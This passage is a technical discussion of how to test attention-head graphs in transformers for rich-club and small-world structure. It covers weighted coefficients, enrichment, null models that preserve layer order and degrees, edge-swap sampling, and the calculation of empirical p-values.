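Here $r$ is a cut-off on whatever property makes a node "rich", and $W_{>r}$ is the total weight of the $E_{>r}$ edges among the rich nodes. The denominator is the total weight of the $E_{>r}$ strongest edges in the whole network. In their example, the six edges among the rich nodes have a total weight of 14 and the six strongest edges in the network have a total weight of 21, so $\phi^w = 14/21 \approx 0.67$.

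Like φ, this measure needs a null value for comparison. When richness is measured by degree, Opsahl and colleagues keep every edge in place and shuffle the weights among them. In a network of 676 US airports, the best-connected airports had only a slight tendency to be linked to one another, but the routes between them carried far more seats than expected. Among physicists who wrote papers together, those with many co-authors tended to work with one another, but no more intensively than expected by chance. In an online network of students, the most connected students rarely wrote to one another, but those who did exchanged more messages than expected.

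The airport result also depends on the null model. When Opsahl and colleagues instead define richness as strength, the sum of a node's edge weights, they shuffle each node's weights only among its own outgoing edges, which preserves their total. By this test, busy airports concentrate their traffic on one another. Opsahl and colleagues note that *Rich-club vs rich-multipolarization phenomena in weighted networks* (2008) reported a sharply contrasting result, using a different null model that also preserved strength.

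Other weighted coefficients use different denominators. Alstott, Panzarasa and colleagues (2014), in *A Unifying Framework for Measuring Weighted Rich Clubs*, set out nine, each based on a different assumption about how much weight the rich nodes could share. They show that all nine cancel when the null model makes the same assumption, which leaves

$$\phi^{w}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{null}}}$$

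where $C$ is the total weight of the edges among the rich nodes. (It is not the clustering coefficient here.) The choice of null model then determines which kind of club the ratio measures. Shuffling the edges and ignoring weights tests for a topological club. Keeping the edges and shuffling the weights tests for a weighted one. Shuffling both gives a mixture.

A test that mixes the number of edges with their weights can be misleading. Alstott and colleagues analysed a network of 1,170 regions of the human cortex, with edges weighted by the number of nerve fibres. The hubs shared more edges than expected, but those edges had lower weights than expected. When the null model shuffled both edges and weights, the brain still appeared to have a rich club, because the extra edges more than offset the low weights. Several earlier studies had combined the two effects unintentionally. They calculated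 the denominator as if the number of edges among the hubs were fixed, but used null models that allowed it to change.

In the eight-head graph, the edges from A1 to B1, B1 to C1, and C1 to D1 keep their earlier strength of 0.8, and the direct edge from A1 to D1 keeps its strength of 0.3. The other eight edges each have a strength of 0.1. The edges among the four hubs have a total weight of 2.9. They are half of the graph's edges, so shuffling the weights gives them an average total of 1.75, half of the graph's total weight of 3.5. The weighted ratio is therefore 2.9/1.75, or 1.66, even though the degrees fully explain the topological club. Only about 3% of shuffles place all four of the strongest edges among the hubs.

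Shuffling weights never creates an edge that the transformer's architecture forbids, but it can fail to preserve a trend across layers. If influence weakens with distance, an unrestricted shuffle moves strong short-range weights onto long-range edges. Shuffling only among edges that span the same number of layers avoids this. In the example, this restriction lowers the expected weight to 1.5 and raises the ratio to 1.93, because all the long-range edges join hubs and most of them are weak. In another graph, it could make a weighted rich club disappear.

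When a researcher keeps every measured influence as a weighted edge, nearly every head has a degree of 132, so degree no longer identifies hubs. The natural alternative is strength, the total weight of a head's edges. The null model then needs to preserve whichever total defines the hubs, whether incoming, outgoing, or both. Otherwise hubs can appear to form a rich club simply because their edges are strong overall.

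### Enrichment

A hub can have few edges within the core even when normalised φ is above one. A graph of 100 nodes and 200 edges has an average degree of 4 and a density of 4%. If its five hubs form a ring, the density among them is 50%, but each hub has only two edges to other hubs. The core is denser than the whole graph because it has far fewer pairs of nodes, even though it has half as many edges per node.

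Ramirez, Barjuan and Serrano (2026), in *How Rich is the Rich-Club?*, propose the enrichment coefficient to capture this difference:

$$\epsilon(k) = \frac{2E_{>k}/N_{>k}}{\langle k\rangle}$$

The numerator is the average number of edges that each hub has to other hubs, and $\langle k\rangle$ is the average degree in the whole graph. The five-hub ring has an ε of 0.5. A core is enriched if ε exceeds 1, which happens when removing the other nodes deletes fewer edges per removed node than half the average degree. In the eight-head graph, half the average degree is 1.5. Removing A2 and D2 deletes one edge per removed head, so ε is 1.11. Removing B2 and C2 as well brings the deletions to 1.5 per removed head, so ε falls to 1.

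Dividing ε by its null value gives the normalised φ, because the number of hubs and the average degree both cancel. ε is therefore useful only in its raw form, which can't show that a core exceeds chance. Ramirez and colleagues recommend using ε and the normalised φ together, and call a network that passes both tests a "super rich club". Of the 14 real networks they classify, six passed both, six had a rich club without enrichment, and two had enrichment without a rich club. The six that passed both include a map of the Internet, although Colizza and colleagues had found no rich club in an earlier map.

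Networks with a rich club but no enrichment included power grids, road networks and random geometric graphs, an artificial model that scatters nodes over a plane and links those that are close together. Distance between layers may have the same effect in a transformer.

Ramirez and colleagues also tested whether enriched cores matter more. They removed all the edges among the 10% of nodes with the highest degree. In a standard approximation of how an infection spreads, the infection rate needed for an outbreak rose by about 78% in networks with a super rich club, compared with 16% in those with a rich club alone. Enriched networks have more edges in a core of this size by definition, so removing them all takes away more of the network. As a control, they removed the same number of edges at random. This had a smaller effect, and the difference between targeted and random removal was larger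 in enriched networks.

These results don't carry over directly to a directed transformer graph. The outbreak threshold is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. In a directed graph without cycles, every eigenvalue is zero, so the threshold is infinite whether or not there is a core. Ignoring edge direction gives a finite threshold, but it also lets the infection travel backwards through the layers.

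Density is also a problem, because Ramirez and colleagues designed ε for sparse networks. If a 144-head graph keeps a quarter of its possible edges, the average degree is 33. The top 10% is about 14 heads, each of which can connect to at most 13 others in the group, so ε can't exceed 13/33, or 0.39. At 5% density, the average degree is 6.6 and ε can reach almost 2. Researchers should check that the graph's density allows enrichment before reporting that a core isn't enriched.

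### A rich club among cortical neurons

The closest biological parallel to a rich club of attention heads comes from *Rich-Club Organization in Effective Connectivity among Cortical Neurons* by Nigam, Shimono and colleagues (2016). They recorded an hour of spontaneous activity in cultured slices of mouse somatosensory cortex, using an array of 512 electrodes spaced 60 micrometres apart. The array sampled 20,000 times a second and recorded up to 500 neurons at once. They used transfer entropy to estimate the directed flow of information between pairs of neurons.

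About 70% of the information passed through 20% of the neurons. The neurons with the highest incoming and outgoing transfer were more strongly connected to one another than expected by chance. Nigam and colleagues found similar results in recordings from living rodents. The earlier *Patterns of information flow in local cortical networks* (Nigam, Sporns and colleagues, 2014) analyzed 15 cultures with an average of 347 neurons and attributed 80% of the flow to 20% of the neurons. It ranked neurons by their total outgoing transfer and compared a weighted rich-club coefficient with the value expected by chance.

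When totals are this skewed, we should expect strong links by chance between the few neurons that account for most of the transfer. To show that these links are stronger than the neurons' totals alone would produce, we need a null model that preserves each neuron's total.

Nigam and colleagues call their networks effective connectivity, but they infer the connections from recordings using transfer entropy, a statistical measure. Two neurons can appear to exchange information when a third drives both at slightly different delays. Activation patching would give stronger evidence of influence between attention heads.

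In a transformer, the layers alone could produce a rich-club excess as large as one measured in primate cortex. *Uniting functional network topology and oscillations in the fronto-parietal single unit network* reports that hub neurons recorded in behaving primates shared up to 15% more connections than in comparison networks. The toy network that linked heads at random up to sixteen layers apart had a middle core about a sixth denser than its degree-preserving shuffle. *Rich-club connectivity, diverse population coupling, and dynamical activity patterns* describes a larger excess in a simulated cortical circuit, where the neurons with the highest total degree shared over 30% more connections than in random networks with the same in-degrees and out-degrees.

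## Building null models that keep density, degree and layer order

Holding a property fixed in a null model rules out that property as a trivial explanation for a high coefficient. The table lists the null models from loosest to strictest.

| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Density only | The number of heads and edges | Any graph with this many edges would score as high |
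| Undirected degrees | Also each head's degree | A few heads have many edges |
| In- and out-degrees with layer order | Also each head's layer and its separate counts of incoming and outgoing edges | Early heads mostly send and late heads mostly receive |
| Layer-pair density | Also the number of edges between each pair of layers | Some layers influence each other more than others do |
| Shuffled weights | Every edge, and the set of weights between each pair of layers | Strong edges lie between particular layers |

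Even the density-only null should draw its edges from pairs of heads in different layers, because heads in the same layer cannot influence each other. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, drawing from all 10,296 pairs would put about 8% of the edges inside layers.

A null model that preserves only undirected degree has a similar weakness. It keeps a head's total at, say, 30 edges, but 25 of them may be outgoing in one random graph and only 10 in another. If the model also ignores layer order, some of those edges run from later layers to earlier ones.

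### Fixing in-degrees, out-degrees and layer order

In *Random acyclic networks* (2009), Karrer and Newman designed a random graph model for networks whose nodes have a natural order, such as scientific papers, which can cite only earlier papers. Their longer paper, *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (2009), lists feed-forward neural networks among the cases it covers.

Adapted to a transformer, the method gives each head one loose end for every outgoing edge and one for every incoming edge. It then goes through the layers from first to last and joins each incoming end to a random outgoing end that is still free in an earlier layer. This works only if enough free ends are available at every layer $\ell$:

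$$\lambda_\ell = \sum_{\text{layer}(i)<\ell} k_i^{\text{out}} - \sum_{\text{layer}(i)\le\ell} k_i^{\text{in}} \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $k_i^{\text{out}}$ and $k_i^{\text{in}}$ are the out-degree and in-degree of head $i$. $\lambda_\ell$ must be zero at the last layer. It is also the number of edges that pass over layer $\ell$, from an earlier layer to a later one. In the eight-head graph, two edges pass over layer B (A1 to C1 and A1 to D1).

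The method is fast, but it can join the same two heads more than once. Karrer and Newman point out that such repeats are negligible in large, sparse networks, but transformer graphs are often small and dense. At a density of 25%, roughly one edge in nine would repeat another, compared with one in forty at 5%. Edge swaps therefore work better for dense graphs.

Layer order strongly affects which heads a null model links. Suppose every possible edge is equally likely. By Karrer and Newman's formula for large networks, a head a tenth of the way through the model is then 2.8 times as likely to influence a head at a fifth of the depth as it would be in a null model without layers. For a target at nine tenths of the depth, it is only 0.6 times as likely. This is how random edges produced a rich club among the heads with the highest out-degree, most of which are in the first two layers.

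Karrer and Newman show that in-degrees, out-degrees and layer order together determine how many edges cross the boundary between any two neighbouring layers. Adding up these crossings gives the total number of layers that all the edges span, so the average span is fixed too. A null model that keeps degrees and layer order therefore also keeps some of the tendency for influence to be stronger between nearby layers, even though this is not an explicit constraint.

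Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks*, show how much the choice of null model can matter. In the cell lineage of the worm *C. elegans*, which links each cell to the cells it divides into, they measured how varied the combinations of out-degree and in-degree are at the two ends of an edge. The variety was more than 220 standard deviations below the average for random graphs that kept only undirected degrees and put the cells in a new random order. It was less than two standard deviations from the average for random graphs that kept in-degrees, out-degrees and an order consistent with the real one. Nearly every cell has exactly one parent, which is enough to explain the pattern.

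Their algorithm needs one change for transformers. It derives layers from the graph itself and numbers the nodes within each layer at random. Because new edges only have to follow this numbering, they can link two nodes in the same layer. A transformer version should check new edges against the heads' real layers instead.

### Two artificial networks

The next examples use invented networks, and their figures are rough calculations made for illustration.

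Suppose a model has very many layers, and any two heads within a quarter of its depth of each other have a 0.4 probability of being linked. Heads farther apart are never linked. About 44% of pairs are close enough, so the density is 17.5%. As in the first toy network, linking only nearby heads raises clustering, here to 0.33. Ignoring direction, the average path is 2.14 steps, compared with 1.83 in a random graph of the same density.

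| Null model | Clustering relative to null | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Density only | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Undirected degrees | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| In- and out-degrees with layer order | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| The same with layer-pair density | 1.0 | 1.0 |

This graph passes the usual small-world test (σ > 1) against either of the two looser nulls, even though its only organisation is a preference for nearby layers. Keeping undirected degrees hardly changes the result, since most heads have similar degrees. Keeping in-degrees, out-degrees and layer order removes most of the excess clustering because it fixes the average span. But some edges in those random graphs cross more than a quarter of the depth and shorten the paths, so σ drops below one. Only the null that keeps the density between each pair of layers brings both the clustering ratio and σ to one.

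The effect is smaller in models with fewer layers, because two neighbours are more often in the same layer, where they can't link. σ against the density-only null is about 1.5 for a model with 48 layers of 12 heads and about 1.2 for one with 12 layers of 12 heads.

In the other example, which concerns rich clubs, a model has 12 layers of 12 heads. Edges are placed at random, filling 40% of the possible edges within the first six layers, 10% within the last six and 2% between the two halves. Heads in the first half have about 25 edges each and those in the second half about seven, so a degree cut-off separates them almost perfectly. The 72 heads in the first half have 864 edges among them. A shuffle that keeps only degrees would give them about 709, so the normalised φ is 1.22. This shows only that one half of the model has more edges than the other. If the null model also keeps the number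 of edges within and between the halves, the normalised φ is exactly one.

In this case, in-degrees and layer order are enough to fix the number of edges inside the first half, because every edge into a head there must also start there.

That shortcut fails when the dense part is in the middle. The earlier toy network with links up to 16 layers apart had a middle core about a sixth denser than in its degree-preserving shuffle. The same core is about 13% less dense than in a null that preserves in-degrees, out-degrees and layer order. This null's random graphs have the right average span, but too many of their edges are very short, and short edges tend to stay inside the core. Depending on the null, researchers could report a rich club or its opposite in a network that has neither. A null that preserves the density between each pair of layers again gives a ratio of one.

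*A Path Already Walked* is inconsistent about what the null model must preserve. Its protocol for attention heads specifies a null that keeps layer order and layer-pair density, but its list of proposed tests requires only a degree-preserving null for rich clubs. Both the dense half and the middle core would pass as rich clubs under that weaker standard.

### The same dispute in neuroscience and ecology

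In the early 2000s, neuroscientists argued over this problem as it applied to motifs, which are small patterns of links that occur more often than expected. One motif is the feed-forward loop, the only kind of triangle that a transformer's layer order allows.

*On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences* (Milo, Kashtan and colleagues) compared the neural network of *C. elegans* with random graphs that kept each neuron's in-degree and out-degree. The random graphs had 88 feed-forward loops on average. The real network had about 125, which is 3.6 standard deviations above that average.

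Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected in 2004 that comparisons like this ignored where the neurons are. Neurons that lie close together may be more likely to connect, and if A is near both B and C, then B and C are probably near each other, so loops would form without any selection for them. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) describes this objection as deeper than earlier complaints about faulty sampling, because it applies even when the random graphs are drawn correctly. Further exchanges led to null models that take distance into account. Distance between layers has the same role in a transformer, so the same objection applies to motif counts in attribution graphs.

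Ecologists had met the problem earlier. In 1975, Jared Diamond argued from the distribution of birds on islands around New Guinea that certain species never live together. Connor and Simberloff replied that random arrangements might look much the same. *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices* (Fout, Fosdick and Hitt, 2020) recounts that Connor and Simberloff's random arrangements kept the number of species on each island and the number of islands for each species. They also placed a species only on islands of a size it was known to inhabit, which is an early version of forbidding edges. Diamond objected that the null model still left out important forces, such as how well each species disperses, so the choice of what to hold fixed depended on biology as well as statistics.

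### The edge-swap algorithm

Researchers usually build degree-preserving nulls by starting with the real graph and swapping the ends of its edges. For a transformer, the steps are:

1. Pick two edges at random, from a to b and from c to d.
2. Propose replacing them with edges from a to d and from c to b.
3. Accept the swap if both new edges run from an earlier layer to a later one and neither is already in the graph. Otherwise leave the graph as it is.
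4. Count the step either way. After a set number of steps, record the graph and continue.

Every head keeps its in-degree and out-degree, because a and c still send one edge each, and b and d still receive one each.

To preserve layer-pair density, a and c must also be in the same layer, or b and d must be. Suppose a and c are both in layer 2, b is in layer 5 and d is in layer 9. Both before and after the swap, one edge runs from layer 2 to layer 5 and one from layer 2 to layer 9. Erdős, Hartke and colleagues (2015) state in *Graph realizations constrained by skeleton graphs* that, for undirected graphs, a swap preserves the number of edges between every two classes of nodes if and only if a and c are in the same class or b and d are.

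With 12 layers and evenly spread edges, only about 22% of random edge pairs share a source layer or a target layer, so the condition rejects most pairs. At a density of 25%, one of the proposed edges is often already present, so roughly one attempt in nine succeeds. Drawing only from pairs that share a layer is quicker and introduces no bias, because the number of such pairs depends only on the layer-pair counts, which never change.

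#### Rejected swaps

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. According to *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, most incorrect versions of the algorithm fail to count the current graph again after a rejected swap. As a result, they sample graphs that allow many swaps too often.

A test network from Milo and colleagues shows how large the bias can be. One node sends ten edges, another receives ten, and ten more nodes each receive one and send one. If layers are ignored, 91 graphs have these degrees. In one of them, the sender links to all ten ordinary nodes, which all link to the receiver. In the other 90, one of the sender's edges goes directly to the receiver. The first graph allows 90 swaps and each of the others allows 17. If the algorithm tries again after a rejection without counting it as a step, it visits the first graph one time in 18 instead of one in 91. When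 Milo and colleagues counted rejections as steps, all 91 graphs appeared equally often, within sampling error.

#### How many swaps are enough

Too few swaps leave the random graphs similar to the original, which raises the null value and hides real structure. Milo and colleagues found that the number of feed-forward loops in a gene network from the bacterium *E. coli* settled after about one swap per edge. They suggest that 100 attempts per edge is more than adequate for many networks. A 144-head graph with a quarter of its possible edges has 2,376 edges, so 100 attempts per edge comes to about 240,000 for each random graph. This takes far less computation than measuring the edges.

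This advice is based on experience, as Milo and colleagues note that no general limit is known on how long the process needs. *New classes of degree sequences with fast mixing swap Markov chain sampling* (2016) studies particular kinds of degree sequence, including cases with forbidden edges. The layer-pair condition also rejects more swaps than were rejected in Milo and colleagues' tests, so researchers studying transformers should check that their own runs are long enough, either by plotting the statistic against the number of attempted swaps or by tracking the share of original edges that have been removed.

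Goñi and colleagues use that share to measure dissimilarity. It is unlikely to reach 100%. Two unrelated random graphs at a density of 25% share about a quarter of their edges, so dissimilarity would level off near 75%, or lower if some heads link to almost everything. In a citation network with such hubs, it levelled off at 70% when the swaps preserved in-degrees and out-degrees, compared with 87% when they preserved only undirected degrees.

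#### Whether swaps can reach every graph

The algorithm samples fairly only if some series of swaps leads from any permitted graph to any other. This has long been known to hold for undirected graphs with fixed degrees, but it can fail when some edges are forbidden. Fout and colleagues give a three-node example in which two arrangements satisfy all the constraints but no swap connects them.

Fout and colleagues also prove that the problem can't arise when the forbidden edges follow an order, as in citation networks, where no paper can cite a later one. Layer order meets this condition. If the rows of a table list possible senders from the last layer to the first, and the columns list possible receivers from the first layer to the last, the forbidden pairs form a staircase in one corner. Swaps can therefore reach every graph with the given in-degrees, out-degrees and layer order. The theorem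 doesn't cover graphs with a separate node for each token, because their edges must follow both layer order and token order, and the forbidden pairs no longer form a single staircase.

Layer-pair density can make swaps fail even in a small graph. The table shows two graphs, each with eight heads in four layers. Their edges differ from those in the earlier eight-head example.

| Head | Sends edges to, in graph 1 | Sends edges to, in graph 2 |
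|---|---|---|
| A1 | C1 | D1 |
| A2 | C1, D1, D2 | C1, C2, D1 |
| B1 | D1 | C1 |
| B2 | C1, C2, D1 | C1, D1, D2 |

Each head has the same in-degree and out-degree in both graphs. Both graphs also have two edges each from A to C, A to D, B to C and B to D. No other graph meets these conditions. But every swap that keeps the layer-pair counts would duplicate an existing edge, so a swapping algorithm that starts with graph 1 never leaves it.

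Making two swaps at once solves this problem. Exchanging the ends of A1→C1 and B1→D1 changes the layer-pair counts, and exchanging the ends of A2→D2 and B2→C2 at the same time restores them. Erdős and colleagues also needed an additional operation, which they call a double swap, in both undirected cases they studied. Their proofs don't extend to a transformer in which four or more layers all influence one another.

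Czabarka, Dutle and colleagues (2013) showed in *On Realizations of a Joint Degree Matrix* that swaps can reach every graph with a given number of edges between nodes of each pair of degrees. They also found an error in an earlier proof of the same claim. Swaps may not reach every graph if a researcher wants to test for a rich club while holding clustering fixed. *Swap connectivity for two graph spaces between simple and pseudo graphs* (2017) gives cases with fixed degrees and triangles in which even moves that change up to eight edges at once can't connect all the graphs.

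A looser version of the strict null avoids the difficulty. Fout and colleagues give each possible edge a weight $w$ that sets how likely it is, and accept a swap that passes the other checks with probability

$$\frac{w_{ad}\,w_{cb}}{w_{ab}\,w_{cd}+w_{ad}\,w_{cb}}$$

Suppose edges between neighbouring layers have a weight of 0.8 and longer edges have a weight of 0.2. A swap that replaces edges spanning one and three layers with two edges that each span two layers goes ahead 20% of the time, and the reverse swap goes ahead 80% of the time. A researcher can give each pair of layers its own weight and adjust the weights until the random graphs have, on average, the right number of edges between each pair. Every node keeps its exact degree, and the proof for layer order still holds as long as every possible edge has a weight above zero.

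One could instead require a and c to share a layer, and likewise b and d. Swaps then shuffle each pair of layers separately and can reach every arrangement, but they also fix how many edges each head has to each other layer, which is a strict constraint. For most studies, the weighted version is the better choice, but double swaps are better where exact counts matter.

#### Shuffling the weights

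Edge swaps don't take strength into account, so in a weighted graph the researcher has to decide which strength each new edge receives. If each strength stays with the head the edge starts from, every head keeps its total outgoing strength, but the incoming totals change.

For a weighted rich club, it is often clearer to leave the edges in place and shuffle their strengths among edges that join the same two layers. This controls for strong influence between particular layers. It doesn't preserve each head's total incoming or outgoing strength, so it doesn't suit hubs defined by strength.

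### When the constraints leave nothing to compare

A strict null model can leave too few random graphs for a test. In the original eight-head graph, the in-degrees, out-degrees and layer order permit only one set of edges. B1 receives two edges, which must come from A1 and A2. That uses A2's only outgoing edge, so B2's incoming edge must come from A1. C1 receives three edges, which must come from A1, B1 and B2. The same reasoning fixes the remaining edges.

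When the swap algorithm rejects every proposal, it gives no warning and returns as many copies of the original graph as the researcher asked for. σ and the normalised φ are then both exactly one, as they would be for any graph compared with itself. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether the graph has small-world or rich-club structure, although the values look like clear evidence that it has neither.

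When Goñi and colleagues studied the worm's cell lineage, one of their measures had the same value in every random graph, so they could not calculate how many standard deviations separated the real graph's value from the random ones. This happened even though randomization had changed almost all the edges. High dissimilarity therefore does not guarantee that a statistic will vary, and the researcher has to check the spread of the statistic under study across the random graphs.

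The half-dense model above has the same problem. Its edges can move freely, but its in-degrees fix the number of edges within the first half. A null model that preserves layer order and in-degrees cannot test whether the full set of heads in the first few layers forms a rich club, but it can test a group that contains only some of those heads.

Shuffling weights can also produce too few distinct arrangements for a strong test. In the weighted eight-head graph, the edges among the hubs have 1.93 times the weight expected when strengths move only within layer pairs. But only 27 arrangements of the strengths are possible, and even the most extreme has a one in 27 chance (3.7%) of coming up, so no result in this graph could be much stronger evidence.

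Real models leave more room to rearrange edges. Two layers of 12 heads have 144 possible edges between them, and at a density of 25%, the 36 edges can be arranged in a vast number of ways. The constraints are most likely to rule out every alternative graph in small attribution graphs, in layers with only a few active features, and where a hub already has nearly every edge it could have. If that happens, a sensible response is to relax one constraint and state which explanation that leaves open.

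### Nulls made from untrained or shuffled models

Strict nulls can also hide an effect of training. If a model learns to pass information mainly between neighbouring layers, a null that keeps layer-pair density will have the same pattern, so the test won't detect it. A comparison with an untrained model would reveal it.

Researchers make this kind of null by giving random weights to a model of the same design and measuring its graph with the same prompts, edge measure and density. This has an advantage over swapping edges because measurement bias affects both graphs. For example, total effects create triangles that even the strict null doesn't reproduce. An untrained model measured by total effects can also contain such triangles, although not necessarily as many.

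An untrained model differs from a trained one in many ways. Its heads usually spread their attention almost evenly, and no head has much more influence than the others. Keeping the strongest 25% of edges may then select little more than noise. A higher σ in the trained model could come from a few very influential heads rather than from the pattern of links between heads. Comparing the two models' degrees as well as their σ would help to separate these explanations.

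Shuffling the trained weights within each layer preserves their sizes, including any unusually large ones, but destroys their arrangement. Shuffling them within each head also preserves differences in weight size between heads.

Filan and colleagues made both kinds of comparison in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), mainly on image classifiers. They measured how well a network's neurons divide into groups with strong links within groups and weak links between them. Trained networks were usually more clusterable than untrained ones. Trained networks were also often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights, but less reliably, so some of the apparent structure came from the sizes of the weights alone.

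Learned features need particular care because the researcher has to train a new dictionary on the untrained model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues found that features from transformers with random weights scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as features from trained ones. A graph built from features that look meaningful may therefore not reflect training, so comparing it with the untrained graph is necessary.

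Several untrained models are better than one, since each set of random weights gives a single graph. They take more compute than swaps, which need no new measurements. Comparing the trained model with untrained ones shows whether training changed the graph, and swaps then show whether the change goes beyond degrees and layers.

Functional graphs need another kind of null, because swapping the edges of a correlation graph breaks up triangles that correlation creates. Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters of Structural Correlation Networks*, compared three nulls for brain networks built from correlations and concluded that none was perfect. One shuffled the edges, another generated random correlations with a similar overall distribution, and the last randomised the data before correlating them. The choice of null affected both the small-world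 values and the differences between patients and healthy people. At higher densities, it changed which group scored higher.

For attention heads, generating random correlations with a matched distribution is probably the most useful of these methods, because it keeps the tendency of two heads that correlate with a third to correlate with each other. Shuffling each head's activations independently across prompts would destroy that tendency, along with every real relation between the heads. If heads in the same layer are especially similar, the null model also has to preserve that similarity, because a functional graph can have edges within a layer.

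## Testing the statistic against the null models

With a set of null graphs in hand, the researcher computes the same statistic for each of them and sees where the real graph falls. Let $X$ be the value in the real graph, and let $\bar X_{\text{null}}$ and $s_{\text{null}}$ be the mean and standard deviation across $m$ null graphs. Studies express the comparison as a ratio, a z-score or an empirical p-value:

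$$\text{ratio} = \frac{X}{\bar X_{\text{null}}}, \qquad z = \frac{X-\bar X_{\text{null}}}{s_{\text{null}}}, \qquad p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Here $b$ is the number of null graphs whose value is at least as high as the real graph's. The ratio measures the size of the effect, while p estimates how often the null model would produce a value at least this high. σ, SWI and normalised φ are already ratios. To get a p-value for σ, the researcher computes σ for every null graph, dividing by the same null averages.

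### Empirical p-values

Many studies estimate p as $b/m$ instead. *NemoProfile as an efficient approach to network motif analysis with instance collection* gives this version, along with the customary cut-offs of p below 0.01 or z above 2. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that it understates p by about $1/m$ and can produce a p of exactly zero. The true p can't be zero, because the real graph is itself one of the graphs the null model allows. In their example, if a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, about 30 genes will get a p of zero even if no gene has any effect, and those values will still be zero after any correction for multiple tests.

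With the correct formula, the smallest possible p from 1,000 null graphs is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Reaching a smaller value requires more graphs. *permApprox* (2026) discusses extrapolating from the tail of the null distribution instead, but generating more graphs is usually better because edge swaps take little computation.

The number of null graphs also affects how strict the test is. With 19 null graphs, the real graph reaches p = 0.05 only if its statistic is more extreme than all of theirs. The same is true with 38, because a single null graph with a statistic at least as extreme gives p = 2/39, or 0.051. The test is therefore harder to pass with 38 null graphs than with 19. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) studies this effect. Using 99, 999 or 9,999 null graphs avoids the problem at the 5% level.

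### Why a large z can accompany a trivial ratio

A z-score divides the difference between the real graph's statistic and the null average by the statistic's spread across the null graphs, which shrinks as graphs grow. Suppose clustering averages 0.250 in the null graphs and is 0.255 in the real one, an excess of 2%. The table gives rough values for null graphs with 25% density and fixed degrees, ignoring layers.

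| Heads | Standard deviation of clustering in the null graphs | z |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0.0019 | 2.7 |
| 512 | 0.0003 | 18 |
| 1,024 | 0.0001 | 51 |

Clustering exceeds the null model's by 2% in every row. Chance variation averages out much more in the larger graph, because a graph with 1,024 heads has about 178 million possible triangles and one with 144 heads has about 490,000. A z of 51 means that the null model almost certainly didn't produce the difference, but a difference of 2% is unlikely to matter.

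When there are only a few hubs, the normalised φ can be well above 1 without being statistically significant. For example, if the two heads with the most edges are linked in the real graph and in 40% of the null graphs, the normalised φ is 2.5 but p is about 0.4.

Comparing z-scores between models of different sizes is therefore misleading. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) had a similar problem with networks of very different sizes in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, and compared profiles of many small subgraphs instead.

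Converting z into a p-value also requires the null values to follow a normal distribution, and they often don't. An empirical p-value doesn't need this assumption. In *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology*, Fodor, Brand and colleagues (2020) discuss a motif in a fruit fly protein network with a reported z of 2,011.9. Under a normal distribution, this implies a p of about $10^{-878959}$, but they calculate that no motif in that network could have a p below $10^{-20538}$.

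### The rich-club curve as many tests

*Statistical significance of rich-club phenomena in complex networks* (Jiang and Zhou, 2007) proposed a p-value for normalised φ at each degree cut-off. If a researcher tests 20 independent cut-offs at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Real cut-offs aren't independent, because the heads that pass a high cut-off also pass every lower one. The chance is therefore lower than 64%, but it can still be far above 5%.

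The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of cut-offs, is safe but too strict when the tests overlap. It also requires many null graphs. Kruse and colleagues scanned 12 cut-offs and eight time spans in networks of human movement, 96 combinations in total, and used ten null networks. With ten null networks, the empirical p can't fall below 0.09. A Bonferroni correction for 96 tests would need at least 1,919.

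A better remedy is to test the peak of the curve. *Rich-clubness test* (Muscoloni and Cannistraci, 2017) subtracts the null mean from φ at every cut-off and takes the largest difference. It does the same for each of 1,000 null graphs and compares the real graph's peak with theirs. The best cut-off is therefore selected in the same way for the null graphs as for the real one.

Suppose the real curve peaks at a cut-off where only six of 999 null graphs have a value at least as high. The p-value for that cut-off alone is 0.007. But if 71 of the null graphs have a peak at least as high anywhere on their curves, the p-value for the whole curve is 0.072.

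Muscoloni and Cannistraci found that, in a network of yeast proteins, separate tests at each cut-off gave significant results at a few low cut-offs, where most nodes still count as "rich". The test of the peak was not significant (p = 0.357).

Two details of their method need changing for transformers. Plain differences give too much weight to the top of the curve, where φ is noisiest. Dividing each difference by the null standard deviation at that cut-off largely corrects this, and the researcher can also set a minimum number of hubs in advance, such as ten.

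Their null model is also unsuitable, because it ignores layer order and uses swaps selected to lower φ. Their test finds a rich club in the Internet (p < 0.001), although separate tests against ordinary degree-preserving graphs found none at any cut-off. A random graph with the same degrees would tend to have a higher φ than this null, so the test would flag too many random graphs as having a rich club. The peak comparison works just as well with an architecture-preserving null.

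### Null graphs, prompts and models

An empirical p-value describes one measured graph. The result could change with a second set of null graphs, a new sample of prompts or another model, and the variation from each needs to be estimated separately.

The error from null sampling is the easiest to control. If 4% of graphs from the null model would have a value at least as extreme as the observed one, 999 independent null graphs estimate the p-value with a standard error of about 0.006, so a second run could land above 0.05. With 9,999 null graphs, the standard error is about 0.002.

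Edge swapping can be unreliable if the runs are too short. Fodor and colleagues ran a swapping algorithm four times on the same bacterial gene network, drawing 10,000 graphs each time. The p-values for one motif ranged from 0.011 to $10^{-29}$. An empirical p-value from 10,000 graphs can't be below 0.0001, so the smallest figure must come from extrapolation. Running several chains of swaps and comparing their averages would reveal such a problem.

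To estimate how much the statistic depends on the choice of prompts, a researcher can draw a new sample from the existing prompts, with repeats allowed, then rebuild the graph and its null graphs. Doing this many times gives a range for the statistic. If the prompts come from templates, the researcher should resample the templates instead of the individual prompts, because a thousand prompts made by putting different names into five sentences are closer to five observations than to a thousand.

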